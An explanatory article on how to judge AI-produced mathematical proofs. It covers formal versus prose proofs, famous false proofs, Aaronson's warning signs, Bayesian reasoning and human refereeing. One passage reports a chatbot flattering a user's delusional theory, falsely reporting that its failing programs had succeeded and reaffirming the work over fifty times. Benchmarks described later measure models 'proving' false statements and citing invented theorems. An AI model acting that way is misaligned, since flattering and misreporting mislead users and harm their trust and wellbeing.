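# How to judge a mathematical result from an AI system that does not explain it

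## What is missing when an AI system gives a result without an explanation?

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows, step by step, from statements that mathematicians already accept. For most of the subject's history, whoever announced a proof could also explain it. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, describes the convention that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves, take responsibility for it, and answer colleagues' questions about it at seminars and conferences. But a person can now prompt an AI system for a proof and receive pages of argument that they can neither follow nor vouch for.

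The problem became pressing in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October the AI company OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of computer code that nobody had read through.

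### Prose proofs and formal proofs

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe to be true but that nobody has proved or disproved. Once someone proves it, it becomes a theorem. Every proof relies on earlier statements, so mathematicians have to accept some statements without proof, and these are called axioms. One axiom of arithmetic is that every whole number has a next one.

The proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it, takes a few lines. Suppose some fraction equals √2, and write it in lowest terms as a/b, so that no whole number above 1 divides both a and b. Squaring gives a² = 2b², so a² is even. The square of an odd number is odd, so a must be even, and a = 2k for some whole number k. Substituting 2k for a gives 4k² = 2b², so b² = 2k², and b is even by the same reasoning. Then 2 divides both a and b, which contradicts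 the fraction being in lowest terms, so no such fraction exists.

This is a prose proof, and its author leaves the routine steps to human readers. Most readers fill such gaps without noticing, but they have to know that every fraction has a form in lowest terms and see that odd numbers have odd squares because (2m + 1)² = 2(2m² + 2m) + 1.

A formal proof has no such gaps. Every step is written in a fixed logical language, and a program can check it without interpreting the symbols. *Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)* (2018), the text of a discussion at the International Congress of Mathematicians, describes what working mathematicians ordinarily call a proof as a convincing argument that someone could in principle turn into a formal one.

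It has been clear for about a century that mathematical proofs can, in principle, be written and checked formally (Avigad, 2023, *Mathematics and the formal turn*). Doing so in practice became possible only with proof assistants, the first of which appeared around 1970. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal statements and proofs. The standard set in Hales (2014), *Developments in Formal Proofs*, is verification down to the rules of logic and the axioms.

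The proof assistant behind most of the recent AI-found proofs is Lean, which dates from 2013. Its kernel, a small part of the program, accepts or rejects each finished proof. Its community library, Mathlib, holds definitions and theorems that people have reviewed, in more than 1.6 million lines of code by the count of Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*. Mathlib includes the theorem about √2, and its formal statement, the theorem itself as distinct from its proof, is one line:

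`theorem irrational_sqrt_two : Irrational (√2)`

The claim comes after the colon. Mathlib defines `Irrational` elsewhere to mean that a real number equals no rational number, so the meaning of even this line depends on that definition.

Proving the theorem in Lean takes more work than stating it. Lean treats the whole number 2, the fraction 2 and the real number 2 as three different objects, so the proof has to convert between them. The online notes *Irrationality of √2* start by supposing that the real number √2 came from a fraction, whose square would then be 2. They split the fraction into numerator and denominator, clear the denominator, and take absolute values in case the numerator is negative. This gives the equation p² = 2q² in whole numbers, with q not zero, which is roughly where the prose proof began. Trustworthy Systems' *sqrt 2 proof* sets a prose version beside one for another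 proof assistant, Isabelle. Both follow the same reasoning, but the Isabelle version is longer and starts from a more general fact, that the square root of every prime number is irrational.

### Finding a proof and checking one

The proof that √2 is irrational does not include how anyone found it, and a reader does not need to know that to check it. Finding a proof and checking it are separate tasks, and one can be far harder than the other.

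The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed in 1939, is an extreme case. It concerns polynomial rules, which move the points of a space using formulas that involve only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each rule has a Jacobian determinant, which describes how the rule stretches or squeezes the space near each point. The conjecture was that whenever this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial rule moves every point back to where it started. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) gives the full statement.

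In July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample on X, a 216-character formula in three variables that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had produced. According to NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026), the formula's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place. This means the formula cannot be reversed, so the conjecture is false. The search had lasted 87 years, but checking the answer takes only a few minutes with an algebra program.

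That calculation does not depend on how Claude arrived at the formula. A proof or a counterexample contains everything needed to check it, whereas experimenters have to describe what they did because a laboratory result depends on it. Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, argued that AI companies should publish their methods anyway, as experimenters do, so that other mathematicians could use them and disputes over who came first would be easier to settle. One reader of the post objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable, and Woit replied that repeatability was not the issue. Neither argument depended on whether people can judge a proof without knowing its origin. The origin does become evidence when there is no proof to check, because an outsider then has only the track record of whoever makes the claim.

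### Truth, validity and understanding

Someone who hears of a new result may want to know whether the statement is true, whether this particular proof is valid, or why the statement holds. A good prose proof answers all three questions at once, which makes it easy to miss that they are different. Anyone who follows the proof that √2 is irrational is convinced of the conclusion, has checked the steps, and can see why no fraction in lowest terms equals √2, since its numerator and denominator would both have to be even.

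An invalid proof can have a true conclusion. Suppose a person computes √2 to a million decimal places, finds no repeating block of digits, and concludes that the number is irrational. The conclusion is true, but the computation doesn't prove it, since the repeating block might be longer than a million digits.

A valid proof does guarantee a true statement, as long as the axioms are true, but a broken proof says little about the statement either way. On 7 October, the day after its big release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reported. The withdrawal refuted nothing. It only removed a reason for belief. A false statement is another matter, because every purported proof of it must contain a mistake, whether or not anyone can locate it. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, two well-known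 mathematicians of the twentieth century, were among those who claimed proofs of the Jacobian conjecture, and SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* notes that each claimed proof turned out to contain a subtle error. Since July 2026 nobody has to hunt for the error in a new proof of the general conjecture. (The two-dimensional case is still open.)

Understanding is harder to define. A student can verify every line of a proof without knowing why it works or what would happen if one assumption changed. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), written by a working group of mathematicians and other scholars and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, credits proofs with giving both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true. In an open letter of September 2026,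 quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, twenty-five leading mathematicians went further and called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. That ranking is open to disagreement, since an engineer who needs a theorem for a calculation may care only that it is true.

### Five ways a result can arrive

How much an AI-found result leaves open depends on what comes with it.

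A bare assertion comes with nothing to support it. In early September 2026, a rumour circulated online that Anthropic's models had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, and most mathematicians had no information beyond the rumour.

A withheld proof is one that the claimant reports having but does not show. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it did not give the details. On the day of the announcement, such a claim is hardly better than a rumour to outsiders, who cannot check the proofs or, in many cases, which statements they are supposed to prove. Unlike a rumour, however, it commits the company to having something it can later produce. When the advisory group (AGMAI) asked mathematicians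 how a laboratory should handle such a situation, more than 600 replied. OpenAI published its results on 6 October and acknowledged in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's advice.

Some answers come with a certificate, a piece of data that lets anyone confirm the claim with a short calculation. The formula that refuted the Jacobian conjecture is one, but checking it doesn't explain why such a formula exists. That is presumably why Tao published a "digestion" of it the day after Alpöge's post.

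Readers may also be unable to follow a proof written in prose. OpenAI's October release included a 62-page argument that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The argument depends on two other new results from the same release, both of which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed four days later. A reader who gets lost in such a proof cannot tell whether the proof is flawed or they have failed to understand it. Familiar signs of competence help less than they used to. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician who helps to run a test of AI systems called First Proof, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the systems make errors that no human who knew the meaning of the words would make. AGMAI calls such proofs "papers that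 are not yet understood by anybody" and asks the laboratories to rewrite them in the ordinary style of a mathematical paper before release. That would help if the trouble is bad writing, but it may not if the argument itself is too long or too strange.

The last situation is a formal proof too long to read, and the Riemann hypothesis is the main example. Alpöge's code fills 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, and the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib confirmed its validity the day after the announcement. Both this proof and the 62-page paper might be called opaque, since no person can follow them from start to finish, but software has checked every step of the Lean proof, while the paper's validity is still an open question. For the Lean proof, people have to confirm only that the formal statement, which is much shorter, expresses the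 theorem they had in mind. Miranda considers this far easier than checking a proof, but also a task where a mistake is serious, since a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

The Lean proof does not yet explain why the hypothesis is true, and Alpöge does not claim to have a full explanation. In the announcement, quoted in the blogger TheZvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and expected others to simplify the argument massively. Many mathematicians wanted that explanation above all. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* cites Tao's remark in March 2026 that people value the problem partly because they are fairly sure that solving it requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In the days after the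 announcement, it was still impossible to say whether the 17 million lines contain ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

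## What does the history of false proofs teach about a new claim?

Alpöge's announcement followed more than a century of false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Other famous problems have drawn thousands of false proofs, far more than specialists could read, so mathematicians learned to judge most claims from the statement alone or after reading the text for a few minutes. They developed these habits for proofs by human authors, and some fail when an AI system writes the proof.

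### Claims to do the impossible

The easiest claims to dismiss are those that contradict a theorem. Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts, and for a way to draw a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no general method for trisecting angles exists. Each step of a construction finds where lines and circles meet, which requires nothing worse than solving a quadratic equation. Starting from a length of 1, the tools can therefore produce only lengths that come from whole numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. Every such length solves some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Wantzel showed that once the polynomial is broken into factors that cannot be split further, the factor that gives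 the length has degree 1, 2, 4, 8 or some other power of 2. (The degree is the highest power of the unknown.)

Trisecting a 60-degree angle means constructing a 20-degree angle, and with it the length x = cos 20°. Setting θ = 20° in the identity cos 3θ = 4 cos³θ − 3 cos θ gives 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0. This polynomial does not factor over the rationals and its degree is 3, so compass and straightedge cannot produce x. Some angles, including the right angle, can be trisected, but a method for all angles would have to work for 60 degrees.

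Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that π is transcendental, which means that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients. This showed that the circle cannot be squared with compass and straightedge. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so a square of the same area has sides of length √π. Anyone who could construct √π could also construct π, but every length that those tools can produce is a root of such a polynomial.

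Each theorem covers every finite sequence of steps with these tools, so a reader can reject a new construction without finding its error, as with new proofs of the Jacobian conjecture. The reader still has to read the claim itself, because some trisections don't conflict with Wantzel's theorem. A ruler with two marks on it can trisect any angle, and approximate trisections can be as accurate as anyone likes. A rejection also depends on the theorem being correct, and Gwern points out in *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks* that proofs are empirically unreliable. That risk is negligible for these two theorems, since generations of students and teachers have gone through the arguments.

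In 1775, before either theorem existed, the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine claims to have trisected an angle, squared a circle, solved the related problem of doubling a cube, or built a perpetual motion machine. It argued from experience that decades of submissions had contained nothing of value and that the hope of an imaginary reward was ruining families.

People continued to submit proofs elsewhere. The British mathematician Augustus De Morgan described many of these people in *A Budget of Paradoxes* (1872). One was James Smith, a Liverpool merchant who assumed that π is exactly 3⅛, showed that other values contradict this assumption, and took the contradiction for a proof. A century later the American mathematician Underwood Dudley collected hundreds of trisections for *A Budget of Trisections* (1987). Dudley's typical trisector was an older man, often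 retired, who had met the problem at school and thought "impossible" meant that nobody had managed it yet. Many of the constructions were so accurate that no drawing could show the error. False proofs could also convince people outside mathematics. In 1897, fifteen years after Lindemann's proof, Indiana's legislature considered a bill based on a physician's squared circle, and it might have passed if a professor from Purdue University had not happened to be in the building.

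### False proofs of open problems

No theorem rules out a proof of an open conjecture, so a reader who rejects a claimed proof unread might be rejecting a correct one. In 1908 the Göttingen academy announced the Wolfskehl Prize, 100,000 marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The academy received 621 attempts in the first year and thousands over the following decades. Edmund Landau, a number theorist at Göttingen, had cards printed with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, and gave students the manuscripts and the cards to fill in. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem using mathematics unknown in 1908, and collected the prize in 1997.

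The nearest modern equivalent is the P versus NP question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, in a precise sense, and NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The question is whether the two classes are the same. Gerhard Woeginger kept a public list of purported answers, which grew to more than a hundred entries. Roughly half were meant to show that P equals NP, and roughly half that it does not. Both cannot be true, so we can tell without reading the papers that at least about half of them are wrong.

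Professional researchers have also produced false proofs. In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a manuscript of about a hundred pages arguing that P and NP differ. Specialists took it seriously and examined it together on blogs and a shared website. Within days they had found what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* (2010), called fatal flaws. Neil Immerman identified errors in the part that used mathematical logic. Ryan Williams and others objected to the whole strategy of using the way a problem's solutions are spread out to show that the problem is hard, because some easy problems have solutions spread out in much the same way.

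An author's reputation is limited protection against error. In September 2018 Michael Atiyah, who was 89 and had won both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, presented a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Heidelberg, with a written version of five pages. The hypothesis describes where the zeta function equals zero. Experts did not accept the proof, and critics objected that it used almost nothing specific to that function.

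### Aaronson's signs and the barriers

In January 2008, several people asked Aaronson for an opinion on a preprint that described a fast method for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same shape. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, Aaronson asked how anyone could decide within ten minutes whether such a paper is worth reading, deliberately setting aside the author's reputation.

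Half of the signs concern how a paper looks. It may not be written in TeX, the typesetting system nearly all mathematicians use, or its claims may weaken by the end to phrases like "seems to work". It may build on no earlier work, spend pages on textbook definitions, or dwell on the philosophical implications. Aaronson estimated that the TeX test alone catches at least 60% of wrong breakthrough claims, and named two distinguished physicists who fail it.

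The other signs require some knowledge of the field. The authors may have misunderstood the question, or they may go straight into technical details without a new idea. Their techniques may seem too weak for the problem, which Aaronson compares to a twenty-minute drive from Boston that supposedly ends in Beijing. This sign is the vaguest and, in Aaronson's experience, often the decisive one. The last two signs come close to refuting the claim. The approach may conflict with a known impossibility result. Aaronson spent four months proving such a result about quantum computers, and later used it to reject papers without reading them. Or the approach may prove too much, as in the graph isomorphism preprint. Three commenters had vouched for it, but its approach, if sound, would also have shown that P equals NP. The author withdrew the claim.

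Testing whether an argument proves too much can be quick. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Nobody knows a fast method for 3SAT, but there are fast methods for 2SAT, where each condition involves two variables. A referee who commented on Aaronson's post had found that purported proofs of P ≠ NP usually include the claim that there are exponentially many possible solutions and that ruling out each one takes time. The same reasoning applies to 2SAT, where the conclusion is false. One author replied that the proof's lemma failed for 2SAT because 2SAT has a fast algorithm. That reply assumes that 3SAT has no fast algorithm, which is what the proof was supposed to establish.

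Barriers extend this test to whole families of arguments. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered computers with access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of some fixed kind in a single step. They constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. Many proof techniques relativize, meaning that they still work if every computer in the argument gets the same oracle. A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would also apply with the first oracle, where the conclusion is false, and a relativizing proof that P = NP would run into the same contradiction with the second. So no relativizing argument can settle the question, and a referee can begin by looking for the step that fails when an oracle is added.

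Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described another barrier, natural proofs, in 1994. One way to show that a problem is hard is to take the function that gives the right answer for each input and find a property that it has and no easily computed function has. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof natural if the property is also common among functions in general and fairly quick to test for. A property like that would distinguish truly random functions from the pseudorandom ones used in cryptography, which look random but are easy to compute. It could therefore be used to break codes that most experts believe are secure. If those codes are secure, no natural proof can show that P ≠ NP.

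A barrier is weaker than Wantzel's theorem because it rules out a method of proof and leaves the claim open, so someone has to read far enough to see which method the paper uses. The natural proofs barrier also depends on an unproved belief about cryptography, so a paper claiming a proof by a method it rules out would be startling but might be right.

In August 2017 Norbert Blum, a German computer scientist, posted another proof that P ≠ NP. Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man* reported that the first reactions were positive, but that Aaronson offered to bet $200,000 that the proof would not last. The argument had to be wrong, because it would have applied equally to a function that computers can evaluate quickly. Blum withdrew it within weeks.

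### How far a warning sign should move a reader

Aaronson could make that bet because so few earlier claims had been right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how this base rate combines with whatever a reader learns about a paper. In terms of odds,

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the proof is right ÷ chance of the evidence if it is wrong).

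Suppose that 1 in 1,000 purported proofs of famous problems is right. Out of 100,000 such papers, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. Suppose also that a warning sign, such as a missing discussion of the known barriers, appears in 10% of the right papers and 80% of the wrong ones. Then 10 right papers and 79,920 wrong ones have the sign, so a paper with it has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right. Now suppose an expert spends a day looking for a mistake in each of these papers, and that every right proof passes but so does 1 wrong proof in 20. That leaves 10 right papers and 3,996 wrong ones, so a paper that has the warning sign and passes this fairly demanding check still has only about a 1 in 400 chance of being right.

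These numbers are invented, but the result does not depend much on their details. When nearly all claims are wrong, most of those that pass an imperfect check are wrong too. If instead 9 in 10 of an author's claims are right, the same warning sign lowers the chance that a claim is right to 53%, and the same passed check raises it to 96%. A reader therefore has to decide which group a new claim belongs to. This is hard with AI systems because a stranger's chatbot transcript and a paper from a leading laboratory's best model may look alike, and neither source has a long record.

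The multiplication also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent. If a second expert tends to miss the same mistakes as the first, the second favourable report counts for less than the factor of 20.

### Correct proofs that looked wrong

These methods will occasionally reject a correct paper. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a German radio engineer and schoolteacher without a university post, published a proof of a conjecture that went back to Gauss, that exactly nine number systems of a certain kind allow only one way of factoring a number into primes. The paper was hard to follow and seemed to rely on an unproved result, so experts dismissed it. Alan Baker and Harold Stark found accepted proofs in the 1960s. Stark then went back to the paper by Heegner, who had died in 1965, and found that it was essentially right, with a gap that was easy to fill.

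In 1984 Louis de Branges, of Purdue University, had a book-length manuscript that included a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, a statement from 1916 about how fast the coefficients of certain functions can grow. He had announced wrong results before, and few American colleagues wanted to read several hundred pages. Members of a seminar in Leningrad read the manuscript, confirmed the proof and helped to shorten it. De Branges later claimed more than once to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, without convincing other experts, so his record contains reasons for both trust and distrust.

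Even the sign about weak techniques is partly a matter of taste. In 2002 three Indian computer scientists found a fast test for whether a number is prime, using mostly elementary algebra. Commenters on Aaronson's post thought the paper showed three of the signs. Aaronson disagreed because he saw a new idea in the paper and a reason nobody had thought of that idea earlier.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would have failed nearly every test of presentation, since it was a formula posted on social media without references or explanation. The blogger minimaxir (2026) gave the formula to 14 AI models without web access, writing as a user who thought they had found a counterexample. Seven confirmed it, and five rejected it because they wrongly calculated that the determinant was not constant. Of the other two, one ran out of space and one asked for more information. The models' reasoning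 showed little suspicion of an unknown user claiming a historic discovery, even when minimaxir attributed the formula to a cat on the keyboard, so the five rejections seem to have come from bad algebra rather than disbelief.

### What changes when an AI system writes the proof

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter who had not finished high school, asked ChatGPT to explain π. Over the next three weeks the conversation grew into a supposed theory called chronoarithmics, in which numbers change over time. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a transcript with 90,000 words from Brooks and more than a million from ChatGPT. ChatGPT told Brooks that the theory had broken standard encryption, and he wrote to security agencies to warn them. The early programs ChatGPT wrote were real, but when they made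 little progress, it falsely reported that they had succeeded.

Brooks, who is now suing OpenAI, asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it replied that the work was real. By Bayes' rule, these answers were almost no evidence, because a chatbot that agrees with everything gives the same answer whether a theory is right or wrong. A second chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped only when Brooks changed the question. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Gemini first responded to a leading description by comparing him to Einstein. When later asked in neutral terms how likely such a discovery was to be wrong, it put the chance of its being real close to 0%. The Times reporters also had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue the original conversation from various points, and both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional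 User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a later test in which a newer ChatGPT model and Claude resisted a simulated user's delusions, while Grok and Gemini encouraged them.

The Times asked Tao about the theory, and he noticed that it blurred technical terms with their everyday meanings, which a mathematician would take as a red flag. Brooks could not see this, and Tao thought the long, polished, neatly numbered replies made it harder to notice.

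In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured the same tendency on problems with known answers. They started with more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had an AI model use each solution to turn the problem into a plausible false statement. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then edited the statements and discarded the weak ones. For example, a problem that asked for the difference between the largest and smallest areas of a hexagon became a request to prove that the difference is 40, which is false. The researchers asked ten models to prove the 504 statements that remained, and counted how often a model produced a "proof" instead of noticing or correcting the error.

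Even the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, "proved" 29% of the false statements. The worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, "proved" 70%. On problems that called for a full proof, GPT-5 gave false proofs 22% of the time when it could solve the original problem and 48% when it could not, so false proofs were most common where a user would most need help. Telling the models to check the statement first reduced the rate, by 34 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1, but did not eliminate false proofs. Models were also more likely to accept a false statement when the researchers made it look as if the model had proposed it earlier in the conversation.

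BrokenMath used competition problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a successor, BrokenArXiv, which takes statements from the abstracts of new research papers and alters them so that they are false if the paper is right. GPT-5.5 avoided "proving" 72% of 87 such statements. GPT-5.4 avoided 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. GPT-5.4 had scored 95% on the proofs in that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, so skill at proving true statements did not stop it from "proving" false ones.

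These percentages don't measure how often the results that laboratories announce are wrong. Both tests gave the model a false statement and asked for a proof, whereas a laboratory can ask its system for both a proof and a disproof, and discard most of what comes back. The tests also used models from 2025 and the spring of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. But the tests do resemble what happens when an amateur asks a model to prove a favourite idea.

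A model's stated confidence is not a reliable guide to whether its proof is correct. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI in economic theory, calls it uninformative about correctness, which may be slightly too strong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a version of GPT-5.6 greatly overestimated how many of 100 geometry conjectures it could settle, but it ranked them fairly well by how likely it was to settle them. Its confidence could therefore help a mathematician choose which to try first. For finished proofs, however, Petrov and colleagues found that choosing among a model's answers by its reported confidence barely reduced the number of false proofs.

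The five of Aaronson's ten signs that concern presentation have lost most of their value, because anyone can now ask a chatbot for a paper in TeX with a confident conclusion, no philosophical digressions and a long bibliography. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for generating proofs, reports that a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were faulty, including invented theorems and sources that did not contain the result. The warning sign is now a reference that does not support the step that relies on it, which takes far longer to find than a missing bibliography. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, warned in Futurism's *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to "Believe the Hype" About AI* that AI-written arguments can be wrong and still hard to tell from correct proofs.

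Poor presentation can also make a strong result look bad. After OpenAI's October release, a mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, they would have thrown it away. ChatGPT called one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination. Yet in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who said that a human who had produced one of the proofs would have won a Fields Medal immediately.

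Aaronson's suspicion of papers without a new idea also needs revising. It was based on the assumption that if routine manipulation could solve a famous problem, someone would already have done it. That was reasonable when the only people trying were a few hundred specialists with limited time. An AI system can try far more routine manipulations than they could, and may solve some old problems with one that nobody had the patience to attempt.

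Tests that depend on the mathematics itself still work on AI-written proofs. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how well AI systems grade university-level proofs, a human expert marked down an answer by Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it used a construction that a known result appeared to rule out. Wantzel's theorem rules out a trisection whether a person or an AI system wrote it, and an argument for P ≠ NP that applies equally to 2SAT is wrong however well it reads. But a reader has to know the relevant theorem and recognise that it applies, so these tests need an expert's time, and AI systems can produce papers much faster than experts can look at them.

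## How reliably can human referees and AI graders check a prose proof?

Experts who read a new proof usually do so as referees. The editor of a mathematics journal sends a submitted paper to one or more specialists, who advise on whether the result is correct, new and interesting enough to publish. Most are unpaid and fit the work around teaching and their own research over months. They read the main argument closely, rework the steps that look risky, and take much of the rest on trust, including most of the earlier results the paper cites.

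At its best, human refereeing works very well. Six referees divided up the 200-page manuscript in which Wiles first claimed, in 1993, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. One of them, Nick Katz, kept sending Wiles questions about a single chapter until one of the answers did not hold up, which exposed a gap in the proof. Wiles and Richard Taylor needed about a year to get around it.

Mathematicians do not all apply the same standard. Matthew Inglis and colleagues (2013) showed 109 research mathematicians a short purported proof from undergraduate calculus and found that they disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Most of those who accepted the proof did not change their minds after hearing the objection of those who rejected it.

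Nobody has a good estimate of the share of published proofs that are wrong. In 1935 the mathematician Maurice Lecat published a catalogue of nearly 500 errors by more than 300 mathematicians, many of them famous. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 papers that were posted online between 2023 and 2025 and later revised because of a specific error. One author had corrected a calculation and left the main results unchanged. Another wrote that a lemma had failed, that this affected the main result, and that they did not know whether the result was true. Such collections contain only errors that somebody noticed, so they can't be used to estimate how often published proofs are wrong. Formalization finds some errors that nobody had noticed. For example, Axiom Math's computer-checked version of the classification of finite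 simple groups exposed errors in the published proof, most of them minor.

An error can also survive after someone has pointed it out. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem about higher-dimensional categories. Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998 but could not say which step of their proof failed, so it was unclear whether the proof or the counterexample was wrong. Voevodsky, by then a Fields medalist, did not accept that the theorem was false until 2013.

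### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. This arrangement fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales, working with Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof consisting of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data. The text reduces the problem to several thousand ways in which spheres might cluster around a central one. The programs then solve roughly 100,000 optimization problems to show that none of these clusters leads to a denser packing.

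The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, to check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. They ran a seminar on the proof and worked on it for about four years. In 2003 Fejes Tóth reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, wrote to Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". The *Annals* published a shortened version of the proof in 2005.

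The 99% figure was a judgement, since nobody had a collection of similar proofs from which to measure how often they were correct. The referees had tested many individual claims, some of which took weeks to confirm, and all of them turned out to be true. That is good evidence about the parts they could sample, but weaker evidence about the programs, where a mistake might look nothing like a mistake in the text.

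In 2003 Hales started a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof. More than twenty people contributed, and on 10 August 2014 they announced that they had finished. Together, the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle had checked the argument and the calculations, and one group of inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. Hales had reorganized the proof to make it easier to formalize and had corrected mistakes, so Flyspeck did not certify the exact manuscript that the panel had read. None of the mistakes threatened the theorem, so the panel's confidence looks reasonable in hindsight.

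Formalizing proofs has since become much faster. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* describes how Gauss, an AI system from the start-up Math, Inc., formalized Maryna Viazovska's proofs about the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions. For the 24-dimensional case, Gauss received only the paper and turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. But Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said that Lean still lacked the building blocks for many areas of mathematics, and in those areas somebody has to read the prose proof.

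### The abc conjecture

The referees of the Kepler proof understood the argument but ran out of energy to check the calculations. Experts cannot agree on what the argument is in the claimed proof of the abc conjecture.

The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c with no common factor, where a + b = c. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually c is smaller than r, as in 4 + 5 = 9, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r = 30. Exceptions include 1 + 8 = 9, where r = 6. The conjecture is that for any exponent k greater than 1, however close to 1, only finitely many of these sums have c greater than rᵏ.

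In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers, totalling more than 500 pages, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They rely on a theory he had developed largely alone, and several years later few number theorists outside his circle said they could follow it. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German specialists in neighbouring fields, went to Kyoto and discussed the proof with him for several days. They concluded that it had a serious gap at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper.

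The corollary compares the size of a quantity across several copies of the same mathematical objects, so the proof has to specify how the copies' scales of measurement match. Scholze and Stix argued that the proof's matchings disagree by factors of 1, 4, 9 and so on. If one allows enough slack to absorb these factors, the resulting inequality is true but too weak to be useful. Mochizuki replied that they had merged copies that his theory has to keep apart, and had therefore refuted a simplified theory of their own.

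The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal published by Mochizuki's institute. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision to publish them. Publication changed few minds. Scholze repeated the objection in a review of the published version, and a group of mathematicians around Mochizuki continued to teach and extend the theory. Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona later proposed a repaired version of the argument, which both Mochizuki and Scholze rejected.

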